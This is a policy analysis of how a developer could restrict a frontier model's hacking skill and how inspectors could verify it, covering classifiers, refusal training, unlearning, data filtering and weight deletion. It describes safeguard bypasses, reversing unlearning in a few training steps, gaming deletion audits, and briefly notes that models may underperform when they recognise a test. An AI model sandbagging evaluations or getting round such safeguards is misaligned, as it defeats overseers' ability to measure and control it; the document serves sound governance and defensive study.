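A safeguard classifier lets the public use a model for almost everything except the restricted capability. Fable 5's classifiers check both requests and answers. If they detect hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's skills by collecting its answers, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notifies the user. Customers who reached Fable through their own software got only a refusal unless they had set up a retry with Opus, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

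Defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing, so Anthropic sets its classifiers with a wide safety margin. They allow only requests that look clearly safe and block many that are probably harmless. A user who finds a small bypass usually reaches only the harmless material in that margin. Anthropic says the technique that Amazon's researchers found in June 2026 was a bypass of this kind.

The classifiers did well in testing before launch. Outside researchers, offered a reward for finding a universal bypass, spent more than 1,000 hours looking and did not find one. Another outside tester sent harmful cyber requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. These results come from Anthropic, but it also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal bypass in a short first round of testing.

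When Anthropic put Fable back on sale, it reported that its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the safeguards would work against a new one.

The wide margin also affects legitimate users. Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks to Opus in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw them on roughly 8% of the tasks in its benchmark. The new classifier increased false alarms in ordinary coding. Biologists were affected most, because Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut these fallbacks by about 85%, mostly on everyday health and educational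 questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic narrowed the cyber safeguards too. Users can now use it to look for software flaws, but the system still diverts requests to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding product. Fable 5.1 still scored lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work (55.8% versus 60.9%). They are the same model, so the safeguards probably explain most of the gap.

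A classifier blocks the use of a capability but leaves it in the model, like a lock on a ship's guns. Anthropic can still give trusted users access to the capability by offering them Mythos, and it can change the classifier quickly, as it did in the two weeks after the June order. But its own staff can always bypass the classifier, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without it.

At launch Anthropic also announced a restriction, hidden from users, on certain AI development work. In the passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company says it would make Fable less effective at these requests rather than hand them to another model. It would do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs, or applying a small trained change to its weights. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hiding the restriction makes it harder for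 an attacker to tell whether a bypass has worked. But a legitimate user may rely on a poor answer without knowing why it is poor, and an inspector unaware of the restriction could misread a test.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers also train the model itself to refuse forbidden requests. They show it many such requests paired with refusals and adjust its weights until it tends to refuse them. Because this tendency is stored in the weights, anyone who steals them gets it along with the capability. Customers whose requests are refused get no fallback to another model, and the model also refuses some harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

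This training changes how the model uses a skill but doesn't remove the skill. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) taught Qwen3-8B, a downloadable Chinese model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, to refuse questions about the directors of invented films. They trained some copies to withstand an edit to the weights that removes refusals. After the edit, those copies still refused at least 89% of the time, while the ordinary ones stopped refusing altogether. Further training defeated the refusals in both kinds of copy within eight steps (each an adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples), the smallest amount the researchers measured.

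Eight steps take very little time, even on modest hardware. The developer may not even need them, because it probably still has the model from before refusal training. Refusal training is a useful extra obstacle for customers, but it adds almost nothing to the time the developer or a thief would need to restore the capability.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the skill from the model itself. The developer gathers examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. In one common method, further training pushes the model's internal activity towards random values on the first set and keeps it close to the original on the second. The developer stops when the model fails tests of the forbidden skill, then checks which other skills have got worse.

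Proud and Fram tried this on programming, which makes their results especially relevant to hacking. They aimed to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write in the programming language Perl without cutting its success rate in Python or Bash by more than ten percentage points. They measured success by running the programs the model wrote.

When the researchers edited all 36 layers of the network at once, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell slowly from 94% at first, then dropped from 46% to 11% within six training steps. Such a sudden drop makes it hard to stop at the right moment. In five new runs with an automatic stopping rule, three damaged the model's Bash ability too badly before reaching the target for Perl. The researchers then added Bash to the examples the model was supposed to keep, but all five of the next runs also damaged its Bash ability too badly.

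Editing a single layer caused less collateral damage. All five runs removed more than half of the model's working Perl while staying within the limits on such damage. But in all five, further training on just eight examples restored at least half of the loss.

Other experiments found similar weaknesses in unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that one way of scrambling a model's forbidden biological knowledge quickly stopped working when the model was trained further on ordinary Wikipedia text. Someone who adapts an unlearned model for an innocent purpose could therefore restore the knowledge by accident. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that up to 97% of the postcodes a model had supposedly forgotten could be recovered without any retraining.

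Saving the model can weaken unlearning, because developers often round the weights for release, and rounding can return a slightly altered weight to its old value. In two of Proud and Fram's early Perl runs, the effect of unlearning was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the rounded copies than during training. The two measurements used different arithmetic, which may explain part of the difference, and they covered the probability the model assigned to correct Perl, not whether its programs worked. Still, a developer should test the file it will actually run.

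Unlearning can also damage knowledge that the developer wants to keep. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compared eleven unlearning methods on a standard test based on invented authors. Ten did not adequately preserve the information the model was meant to retain.

The models in all these experiments were far smaller than Fable. Unlearning may work better on larger models, but nobody has shown that it does. On present evidence, a government should assume that a developer could reverse unlearning within hours.

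### Distilling an unlearned model

Relearning is fast because traces of the skill survive in the weights, even when the model's answers no longer show it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with a 100-million-parameter model that knew English and Korean. They trained it to give almost exactly the same answers as a model that had never seen Korean. When they then taught both models Korean, the one that had once known it learned much faster. A network that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same answers learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it.

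A developer could therefore make the model unlearn the capability first and then train a fresh network to imitate that model. This is distillation again, used here to keep one skill out of the new network.

Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They set the new weights to

(1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *αβ* × random noise,

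where *α* runs from 0 to 1 and *β* sets the strength of the noise. If *α* is 0, nothing changes. If both are 1, the network starts again from random weights. The damaged network then imitates the unlearned model until its ordinary abilities return. More damage removes more of the hidden skill but takes more computing power to repair.

At its strongest setting, the method produced models that resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% as much computing power. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the original training data. These results come from small models made to forget either Korean or multiplication and division. The method also made unlearning more durable on a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. For a frontier developer, even 60% of the cost of retraining would be very expensive, and any skill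 the unlearned model had lost by mistake would probably be missing from the copy too.

### Training on filtered data

Data filtering keeps the model from learning the forbidden material. The developer searches the training text for that material, removes what it finds and trains a new model on the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that filtering training data works. They compiled a list of terms related to dangerous biology and, in the strictest version, removed every document that contained at least two of them. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version sent some of the suspect documents to a classifier and kept those judged harmless. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

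The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dual-use biology when they judged each possible answer separately. Filtering caused no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The models still resisted relearning the filtered-out material when trained on it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after the original training failed after less than a tenth as much of this training.

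But that attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training and took about 17 hours on two chips. A developer could run a much larger one. The filtered models also answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding another safeguard helped, but every combination failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. An AI agent that can search the web might therefore recover much of what its developer filtered out.

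Filtering training data more precisely can remove more of the target capability with less collateral damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. After the more precise filtering, the model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for frontier use.

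These experiments measure how much training text it takes to restore a capability, but an inspector needs to know how many days it takes. Suppose that relearning takes 10 billion tokens. A thief with a few chips who can process 100 million tokens a day needs 100 days, while a developer who can process 10 billion a day needs one. Both rates are invented, but a real developer would also be faster than such a thief. Filtering therefore protects better against the thief than against the developer, unless someone monitors how the developer uses its computing power.

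Filtering also comes too late for a model already on sale. The developer would have to train a replacement, which can take months, and by then a downloadable model may have the same hacking skill. Filtering suits the next model better, while access limits and classifiers restrict the current one.

### Confining the capability to a removable part

Filters miss some hazardous text and remove some harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classifier O'Brien's team built caught 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. A looser filter would keep more harmless science but let more dangerous text through.

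Shilov and colleagues tried to contain such mistakes by giving the forbidden subject its own part of the network. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved some of its parameters for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters could change. When it trained on text that was clearly about something else, they switched those parameters off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Ambiguous text could change any of the parameters. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

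The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to recover an ordinary model's performance, compared with 13 million after conventional unlearning. A strict data filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, took 92 million tokens to undo as well, but it discarded more useful text. Reserving the parameters made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

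*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, including cybersecurity and virology. Each subject had its own small module, which the operator could switch on or off. One training run could therefore serve customers with different permissions, whereas filtering needed a separate model for each of the five combinations tested. The modules worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

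The modules did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the data. But with a module off, the model still did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model given 60% of the training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. Much of that performance probably reflects general command of language, but the result shows that switching off a module can fall well short of removing the capability.

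The owner can switch a module back on at once and recover the full skill. Keeping the module therefore only restricts access to the skill, as a classifier does, though more selectively. If the developer deletes the module, the skill should be about as hard to restore as in a filtered model. The researchers tested this only against a small amount of retraining, about half a million tokens.

### Deleting the weights

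A developer can remove a capability most completely by deleting the model. It would have to erase the current weights, the backups, the versions saved during training and any copies that cloud companies hold. It would still have its staff, code and training data, so it could restore the capability in roughly the time a new training run takes. Customers would lose everything the model could do and have to use an older or rival model.

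This is more like the scuttling at Toulon than the disarmament in Article 8, and the developer would have no asset left to protect by cooperating.

Deleting only the unrestricted version is more useful. A developer that spends months training a filtered model but keeps the original on a backup drive can restore the capability in the time it takes to load the old file. Unlearning, distillation and filtering therefore lengthen the developer's restoration time only if the original is gone, which is hard to prove. Deletion would also prevent the developer from offering the full model to hospitals and other defenders. An emergency order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act could not require deletion, because the bill would require the developer to preserve the weights.

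### Can a model lose hacking and keep programming?

Every method that changes the weights depends on the developer being able to separate the forbidden capability from the rest. That looks like a reasonable assumption for factual knowledge. Rathi and Radford's model did badly on medicine but retained its knowledge of biology, and few people need to learn from an AI model which mutations make a particular virus more dangerous.

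Hacking is harder to isolate because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Hu and colleagues describe knowledge of cyberattacks as deeply intertwined with general cybersecurity concepts. If unlearning Perl damages a model's ability to write Bash, unlearning something as broad as hacking will probably do more harm.

Roland and colleagues did separate cybersecurity from the rest, and also Lisp, another programming language, from other code. But their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted such text. A model that predicts security papers badly could still find a flaw in a program by reading it carefully. The researchers warn that perhaps no method can cleanly separate capabilities that overlap heavily, and they do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

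How Mythos learned to hack therefore matters, and the accounts conflict. Techyon's *Emergent Cyber-Capabilities in Mythos*, a second-hand account, attributes the skill to improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, not to special training in attacks. Anthropic reports a similar surprise in biology. Its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised ones at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although it had not explicitly trained them to do so.

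Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects instead that the hacking skill came from explicit practice during reinforcement learning. If so, a developer could leave out that practice and train a model that is good at programming but mediocre at hacking. If the skill emerged from general ability, the developer could avoid it only by making the model worse at programming. Techyon's account is no better documented than Beren's suspicion.

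Performance data also leave open whether special training or a broader improvement in coding explains the cyber performance of Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. According to a summary of Epoch AI's analysis on the website jc-aiwiki, the evidence for a leap is much clearer for exploiting flaws than for discovering them. On a combined index of about 15 cyber tests, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

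The best evidence that a developer can limit a model's hacking ability comes from Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". According to Zvi's summary in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the model was more capable overall than Opus 4.6 but about equally good at cyber tasks. This is consistent with the effort having partly worked, but it is a single comparison, and ordinary variation between releases could produce the same pattern. Preventing a modest improvement is also much easier than removing a skill as strong as Mythos's.

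Another approach, suggested by Proud and Fram, is to disrupt the model's ability to connect the many steps that dangerous tasks usually involve, instead of erasing each piece of knowledge. The model might then still explain a flaw to a programmer but fail to complete an attack. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and it could damage legitimate work, because long programming jobs depend on connecting steps too.

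A classifier avoids the problem because it screens requests and answers rather than removing skills. Fable 5.1 can help a customer find a flaw and refuse to write the exploit, even if both tasks draw on the same weights. A government that wants to restrict hacking now will probably have to rely on access limits and classifiers, accept that the developer can lift them in minutes, and guard the weights closely. For dangerous biological knowledge, it could reasonably require filtering in the next model as well.

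### The methods compared

The times below are rough estimates, because most of the experiments used small models and measured training steps or amounts of text rather than time. For every method that changes the weights, the estimates assume that the developer has kept no unrestricted copy.

| Method | What the developer keeps | Main cost to legitimate users | Time for the developer to restore the capability | Protection if a thief takes the weights |
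|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | The full model | People off the list lose the capability | Minutes | None |
| Safeguard classifier | The full model | False alarms and weaker answers | Minutes | None |
| Refusal training | A model with the skill intact | Unnecessary refusals | Minutes to hours | Very little; eight training steps defeated it in one test |
| Unlearning | A model with traces of the skill | Damage to related skills | Probably hours | Little; eight examples restored half of a lost skill |
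| Distilling an unlearned model | A new or partly rebuilt model | Loss of whatever unlearning damaged | Unknown for large models | Close to filtering in small models |
| Removable module | A model with a part it can switch off | Slightly less efficient training | Minutes if it keeps the module; otherwise similar to filtering | Similar to filtering, if the thief does not get the module |
| Filtered training data | A model that never learned most of the material | Weaker help in the filtered subject | From about a day to a full training run, depending on computing power | Good against modest retraining; poor if the thief supplies the missing information |
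| Deleting the weights | Staff, code and data | Loss of the whole model | A new training run | Complete, if no copy survives |

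## Testing whether the capability is gone

An inspector can prove that a model still has a restricted capability by getting the model to use it once. Failed attempts, however many, only make it more likely that the capability is gone. How much more likely depends largely on what the developer lets the inspector do.

Each level of access shows what different people could do with the model, from customers to thieves and the developer's own staff.

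| Access | What the inspector can do | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests as a customer would | Customers using the tested methods rarely reach the capability | Whether the model lacks the skill or a classifier blocks it |
| The model without its safeguards | Run the same weights with the classifiers off | A thief who simply runs the weights gains little | Whether the skill is dormant and easy to restore |
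| Full access to the weights | Compare the model's internals before and after the change, and retrain copies | Restoring the skill takes more than the tested amount of training | Larger retraining efforts and new methods |

Outside testers measuring Fable 5 in June 2026 could only send it queries. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI got refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when Vals counted refusals as failures, so neither score measures what Fable's weights can do.

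According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests because Fable's classifiers pass those requests to Opus. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable, scores far higher than both. An inspector who tested only Fable could easily conclude, wrongly, that the hacking skill was gone.

Sending queries can also reveal the test to the developer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to test Fable on its private questions because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days. A developer that has seen an inspector's questions could train the model to fail them, so an order should let the inspector run the model where the developer cannot read the questions.

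### Fixing the version and choosing the tasks

The inspector should first record exactly which model the developer has declared. For the weights, a cryptographic hash is enough. This is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The inspector should compute it from the file that will run, because rounding the weights for release can partly undo an unlearning procedure. Checking that customers receive this version is a separate problem.

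If the restriction relies on a classifier, the record must also cover the classifier, its settings and any fallback model, because these can change quickly. Fable launched with a hidden limit on help with AI development. By 11 June, two days later, Anthropic had replaced the limit with a fallback to an Opus model, so a launch-day test of that safeguard would already have been out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* attributes the reversal to a backlash among AI researchers and developers.

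Choosing tasks is harder, because the order forbids a skill and the inspector can test only a sample of its uses. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has complained that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". According to ExecutiveGov, its parent agency, NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A restriction order applies to the wider population, so the inspector should draw tasks at random from a large, secret pool that covers the different ways of using the skill.

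A model can completely fail one kind of hacking test and pass another. In July 2026 the American centre, CAISI, and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. Kimi never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. But in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so this does not show that Kimi could break into a well-guarded company. Still, an inspector who had used only the browser test, and counted only whether Kimi ran its own code, would have missed a serious ability.

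### Comparing the model with others

A restricted model's failure on a task is weak evidence that the capability is gone unless the inspector knows that some model can succeed. Kimi's score of 0 out of 41 is informative because the most capable models succeeded on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The inspector should give the same tasks to the developer's unrestricted model. If that model fails too, the tasks are too hard to show whether the restriction worked.

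The other comparison is with models already available to the public. Suppose the unrestricted model solves 50% of the tasks, the best public model 32% and the restricted model 34%. The restriction has removed 16 points of the developer's 18-point lead over the public model, or 89%. Without this comparison, an official might see only that the restricted model still solves a third of the tasks and demand further cuts, which would add little protection because the public model solves almost as many.

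If Anthropic's tests are right, the June 2026 order went wrong because nobody had first compared the model with others. Anthropic found only after the order that weaker and rival models could reproduce the behaviour described in the report that had alarmed officials.

Outside experts reached a similar view, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Dozens signed an open letter arguing that other commercial and open models could reproduce the reported behaviour. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the research behind the order, said that Fable at first refused to review the code, and that the researchers needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing repairs. She regarded producing such scripts as ordinary defensive work. She got the research from Anthropic, but had also advised on an international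 agreement that controls exports of such technology.

The letter goes further and disputes Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 is uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. Tests of the tasks in one report cannot settle that disagreement, because they show only that those tasks were poor evidence of a special danger.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the government reproduce each reported bypass and try it on models across the industry. This would have taken far less time than the eighteen days the June order was in force. But the public baseline will keep rising, so the inspector must repeat the comparison whenever a strong new model becomes available.

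### Drawing out the most the model can do

A restriction will look successful if the inspector doesn't try hard to elicit the capability. The inspector should turn off the classifiers, use a version trained not to refuse if one exists, and give the model the tools and time that a serious attacker would have. UK AISI and CAISI disabled the safeguards on the American models they compared with Kimi to measure the most those models could do. They allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated network.

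The number of attempts also matters. Kimi completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, but that success is easy to overlook because it reached step 17 on average. If its true success rate is 10%, an inspector who stops after three attempts has a 73% chance of seeing no success. Even ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty, because with one success in ten, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 39%.

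When inspectors try to elicit a capability from a model that has unlearned a subject or was never trained on it, they should also supply the missing information. For example, an inspector who tested O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology models without giving them documents or web access would have overestimated the protection from filtering.

Models may also underperform when they recognise a test, so an inspector should treat a poor score as weaker evidence than a good one.

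### Looking inside the weights

Inspectors with access to a model's weights can look for traces of a skill that no longer appears in its answers after unlearning. Most research on how to do this concerns deleted data, such as a person's records, rather than dangerous skills.

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers a model produces internally as it reads a text. The probe had to tell whether the text belonged to the material the model was supposed to have forgotten. If the probe succeeds, the model still processes that material differently from other text.

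They then compared the original model with the unlearned one and divided what the original's internals revealed into two parts:

information in the original = information erased + residual information.

Residual information is the information that both models share, measured in bits. A yes-or-no label such as "forgotten or not" carries at most one bit. The researchers applied five unlearning methods to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using invented author biographies. On the Llama model, the crudest method left 0.41 bits and the best, RMU, left 0.08. A model retrained without the biographies had 0.002 bits, which suggests that the measure detects what it should.

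Tests of the models' answers sometimes ranked the methods differently from measurements of residual information. On the Gemma model, a method called NPO scored 0.73 on a standard measure of forgetting and RMU scored 0.56, yet NPO left about three times as much residual information (0.23 bits versus 0.07). An inspector who saw only the answers would have approved the NPO model, even though it retained more information.

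Residual information also helped predict which models an attacker could restore. It correlated with the success of retraining attacks at 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test based on the model's outputs. But the individual figures are less precise than they look. By the paper's equation, the erased and residual parts should add up to the same total for every method, because every method starts from the same model, yet on Llama the totals range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The ranking of methods, which is similar on all three models, is more trustworthy than any single value.

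### Checking the test itself

A faulty test can fail a model that has forgotten everything it was meant to, or pass one that is merely broken. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, designed an audit to catch both errors. They trained two small models, of 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 extra records, then tested whether the models could be made to forget 200 of them. For comparison, they repeated the extra training with only the other 800 records, so the resulting models were not trained on the 200 at that stage.

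A common test scores how familiar each record is to the model, then compares the scores of forgotten records with those of records the model was never trained on. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten record scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so at 0.5 the test cannot distinguish the two groups. Gulati and Wunder accepted the test only if the reference models scored between 0.45 and 0.55.

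Both reference models scored 0.47 with scientific abstracts, and the test passed. They scored 0.12 and 0.26 with books, so the test wrongly indicated that they remembered books left out of their extra training. This probably happened, at least for the second model, because the "unseen" books came from a different collection. Its score rose to 0.52 when the researchers substituted unused books from the same collection.

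Once the test had passed this check, an unlearned model had to meet three conditions at once:

- it could no longer distinguish the forgotten records from unseen ones;
- its error on the forgotten records had moved at least half as far as retraining would move it, with little movement on the records it was meant to keep;
- its perplexity on retained and other text had risen by no more than 10%.

None of the tested versions of three unlearning methods met all the conditions. At four of the seven strengths tried, one method appeared to meet the first condition but wrecked the model. Perplexity on the text the model was meant to keep rose at least twelvefold, and in the worst case about 49 million times. In the audit, an ordinary update that deleted nothing also moved the error on the forgotten records 6% to 13% as far as retraining did. An inspector could mistake such a change for a small amount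 of forgetting.

Access to both versions of the model proved more useful than access to its inner workings. The change in error between the two versions identified deleted records about as well as the best method that also used the model's gradients (measures of how each weight affects the error), and took less computing time. But even excellent detectors produce many false alarms when their targets are rare. If one record in 101 had been deleted, only 37% to 79% of the records flagged by the two best detectors would have been deleted ones. An inspector searching a developer's logs for rare bypasses would face the same problem.

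The developer should not choose the statistic the inspector relies on. Tiwary and colleagues tested whether a provider could show that it had deleted a user's data, by comparing the probabilities the original and unlearned models assigned to the same answers. Three of the eleven unlearning methods left too little difference to serve as evidence. The researchers then trained the models directly to widen the difference, which raised those three methods' audit scores by more than 0.30 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

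The method was meant to give users evidence of deletion, but a dishonest developer could use the same training to pass an inspection. The second stage would create a bigger problem under a restriction order, because it draws answers from the original model and rejects those that the audit statistic flags. The developer would still be running the original model, while customers would see one that appeared to have forgotten.

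### From deleted data to dangerous skills

Some of these methods would work for hacking, but the numbers would not apply, because the experiments used models far smaller than Fable and tested them mostly on material added late in training. Hacking has no list of records to delete, and a probe that detects knowledge of software flaws would probably react to any good programming model. The inspector would therefore need to run the same probe on a model that programs well but cannot write exploits, and compare the results.

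Such a reference model is the hardest part of the method to reproduce. Gulati and Wunder could retrain a small model on 800 records, but retraining a frontier model without everything related to hacking would cost about as much as building a new one. An inspector could instead use an older model of similar design, or a pair of smaller models trained with and without the hacking material. Either would provide weaker evidence than a retrained copy of the frontier model.

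The audit's main precautions apply directly to skills. The inspector should try each test on models whose abilities are already known, and check that the restricted model has not become worse at everything. One version of the model must pass every test, so that a developer cannot combine the hacking score of one version with the programming score of another.

### Retraining a copy

If an order requires the developer to change the weights, the inspector should try to undo the change through further training. The inspector could start with a handful of examples and double the number each time to find roughly how much training restores the skill. A handful was enough to undo much of the unlearning in Proud and Fram's experiments. The inspector should also try training on harmless text, since that can reverse unlearning too.

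The inspector should also retrain a model that never had the skill and compare how fast it and the restricted model learn it, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean.

The restoration time in the order should determine how much retraining the inspector does. Suppose the order requires that a thief need at least eight days to restore the capability, and the thief can train on 100 million tokens a day. The inspector must then retrain the copy on at least 800 million tokens, more than twice the amount in O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack. If the same eight-day requirement applies to a developer that can train on 10 billion tokens a day, the test needs 80 billion. Few inspectors could afford that, so they would have to estimate the developer's restoration time from smaller runs.

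If retraining restores the capability, the test has created the model that the order forbids. The inspector should therefore run the test on isolated machines, with at least as much security as the original weights have, and delete the copies afterwards. When an order requires only a classifier, the inspector doesn't need to retrain anything, because everyone already knows that the weights contain the skill.

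### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model succeeds at a forbidden task with probability *p* on each attempt. The chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, known as the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column below shows what would happen in use if the true rate were at the upper bound.

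| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 7% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

So Kimi's 41 failures on the browser test are compatible with a success rate of up to 7% on similar flaws, if the 41 are a fair sample. The second row also applies to a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and a popular model may face many more attempts. To keep the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts below 5%, an inspector would need more than half a million failures in a row.

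These calculations assume that every attempt is independent, which is often false even in the test. If an inspector tries ten wordings 30 times each, and the classifier treats each wording the same way every time, the 300 attempts give only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%.

Real attackers violate the assumption more seriously because they learn from each refusal. According to CNAS, 198,000 attempts against one of Anthropic's defences had produced no universal bypass by January 2026. Taken at face value, this puts the success rate below about 1 in 66,000. The next month, UK AISI developed a method that uses a model's responses to improve the next attack, without access to the model's weights. By April, the institute had found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 in six hours. GPT-5.5 is a different company's model, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how quickly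 a new method can make an old test result irrelevant. In early testing of Fable, UK AISI bypassed the safeguards for single questions within hours and for longer tasks within days.

An inspector should report a bound and the conditions under which it holds. For example, the inspector might report that the declared version produced no working attack in 3,000 varied attempts with its safeguards off, so its success rate on such attempts is probably below 0.1%, and that retraining on 800 million tokens did not restore the skill. An official could then be fairly confident that ordinary users, and thieves with modest computing power, would not soon get the capability. The result would be much weaker evidence about a skilled team with a new method, and almost no evidence about the developer's own staff. It should expire, perhaps after a few months or whenever a much stronger attack appears.

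### CAISI's tests of Fable 5

The public has much less than this for Fable 5, only Anthropic's statement that CAISI agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has the experience to judge this. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both institutes tested several versions of its earlier classifiers and found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release.

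But CAISI does not appear to have published its own findings on Fable. NIST's list of the centre's recent publications includes assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, but none of Fable. Anthropic's summary covers only the safeguards, and it omits how many attempts CAISI made, what tasks it used and whether any bypass worked. Nobody has claimed that CAISI found the hacking skill missing from the weights, and Mythos shows that the skill is there.

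The silence may have been deliberate. The Center for AI Safety writes that officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations just after the president's executive order of 2 June. A letter of 26 June, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. According to the letter, the executive order has the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share results from the government's classified cyber tests with developers and researchers.

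The joint assessment of Kimi appeared on 23 July, so any ban was either temporary or partial. The assessment gives the number of tasks and attempts, the computing limit and the results of other models, so readers can calculate an upper bound on an attacker's success rate. They cannot do this for Fable, because "extraordinarily strong" could describe safeguards that withstood 50 attempts or 50,000. That bound would be about 6% with 50 attempts and 0.006% with 50,000.

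## Checking that no unrestricted copy is kept, run or rebuilt

Germany could count the French warships at Toulon, and because a warship cannot be copied, one that lay disarmed in the harbour could not also be armed at sea. But a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, and anyone with access can copy it onto a pocket-sized drive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive. An inspector who tests one declared model therefore learns nothing about other copies.

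The inspector has to establish that customers are getting the tested model, that nobody has kept an unrestricted copy, and that nobody is rebuilding the capability. The available methods work best for checking what customers get and worst for finding hidden copies.

Most research on such checks concerns treaties between states. Baker and colleagues borrow a distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A declaration can be correct, because everything in it is true, and still be incomplete, because it leaves something out. They describe six largely independent layers of verification that could test for both faults:

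- security features built into AI chips;
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

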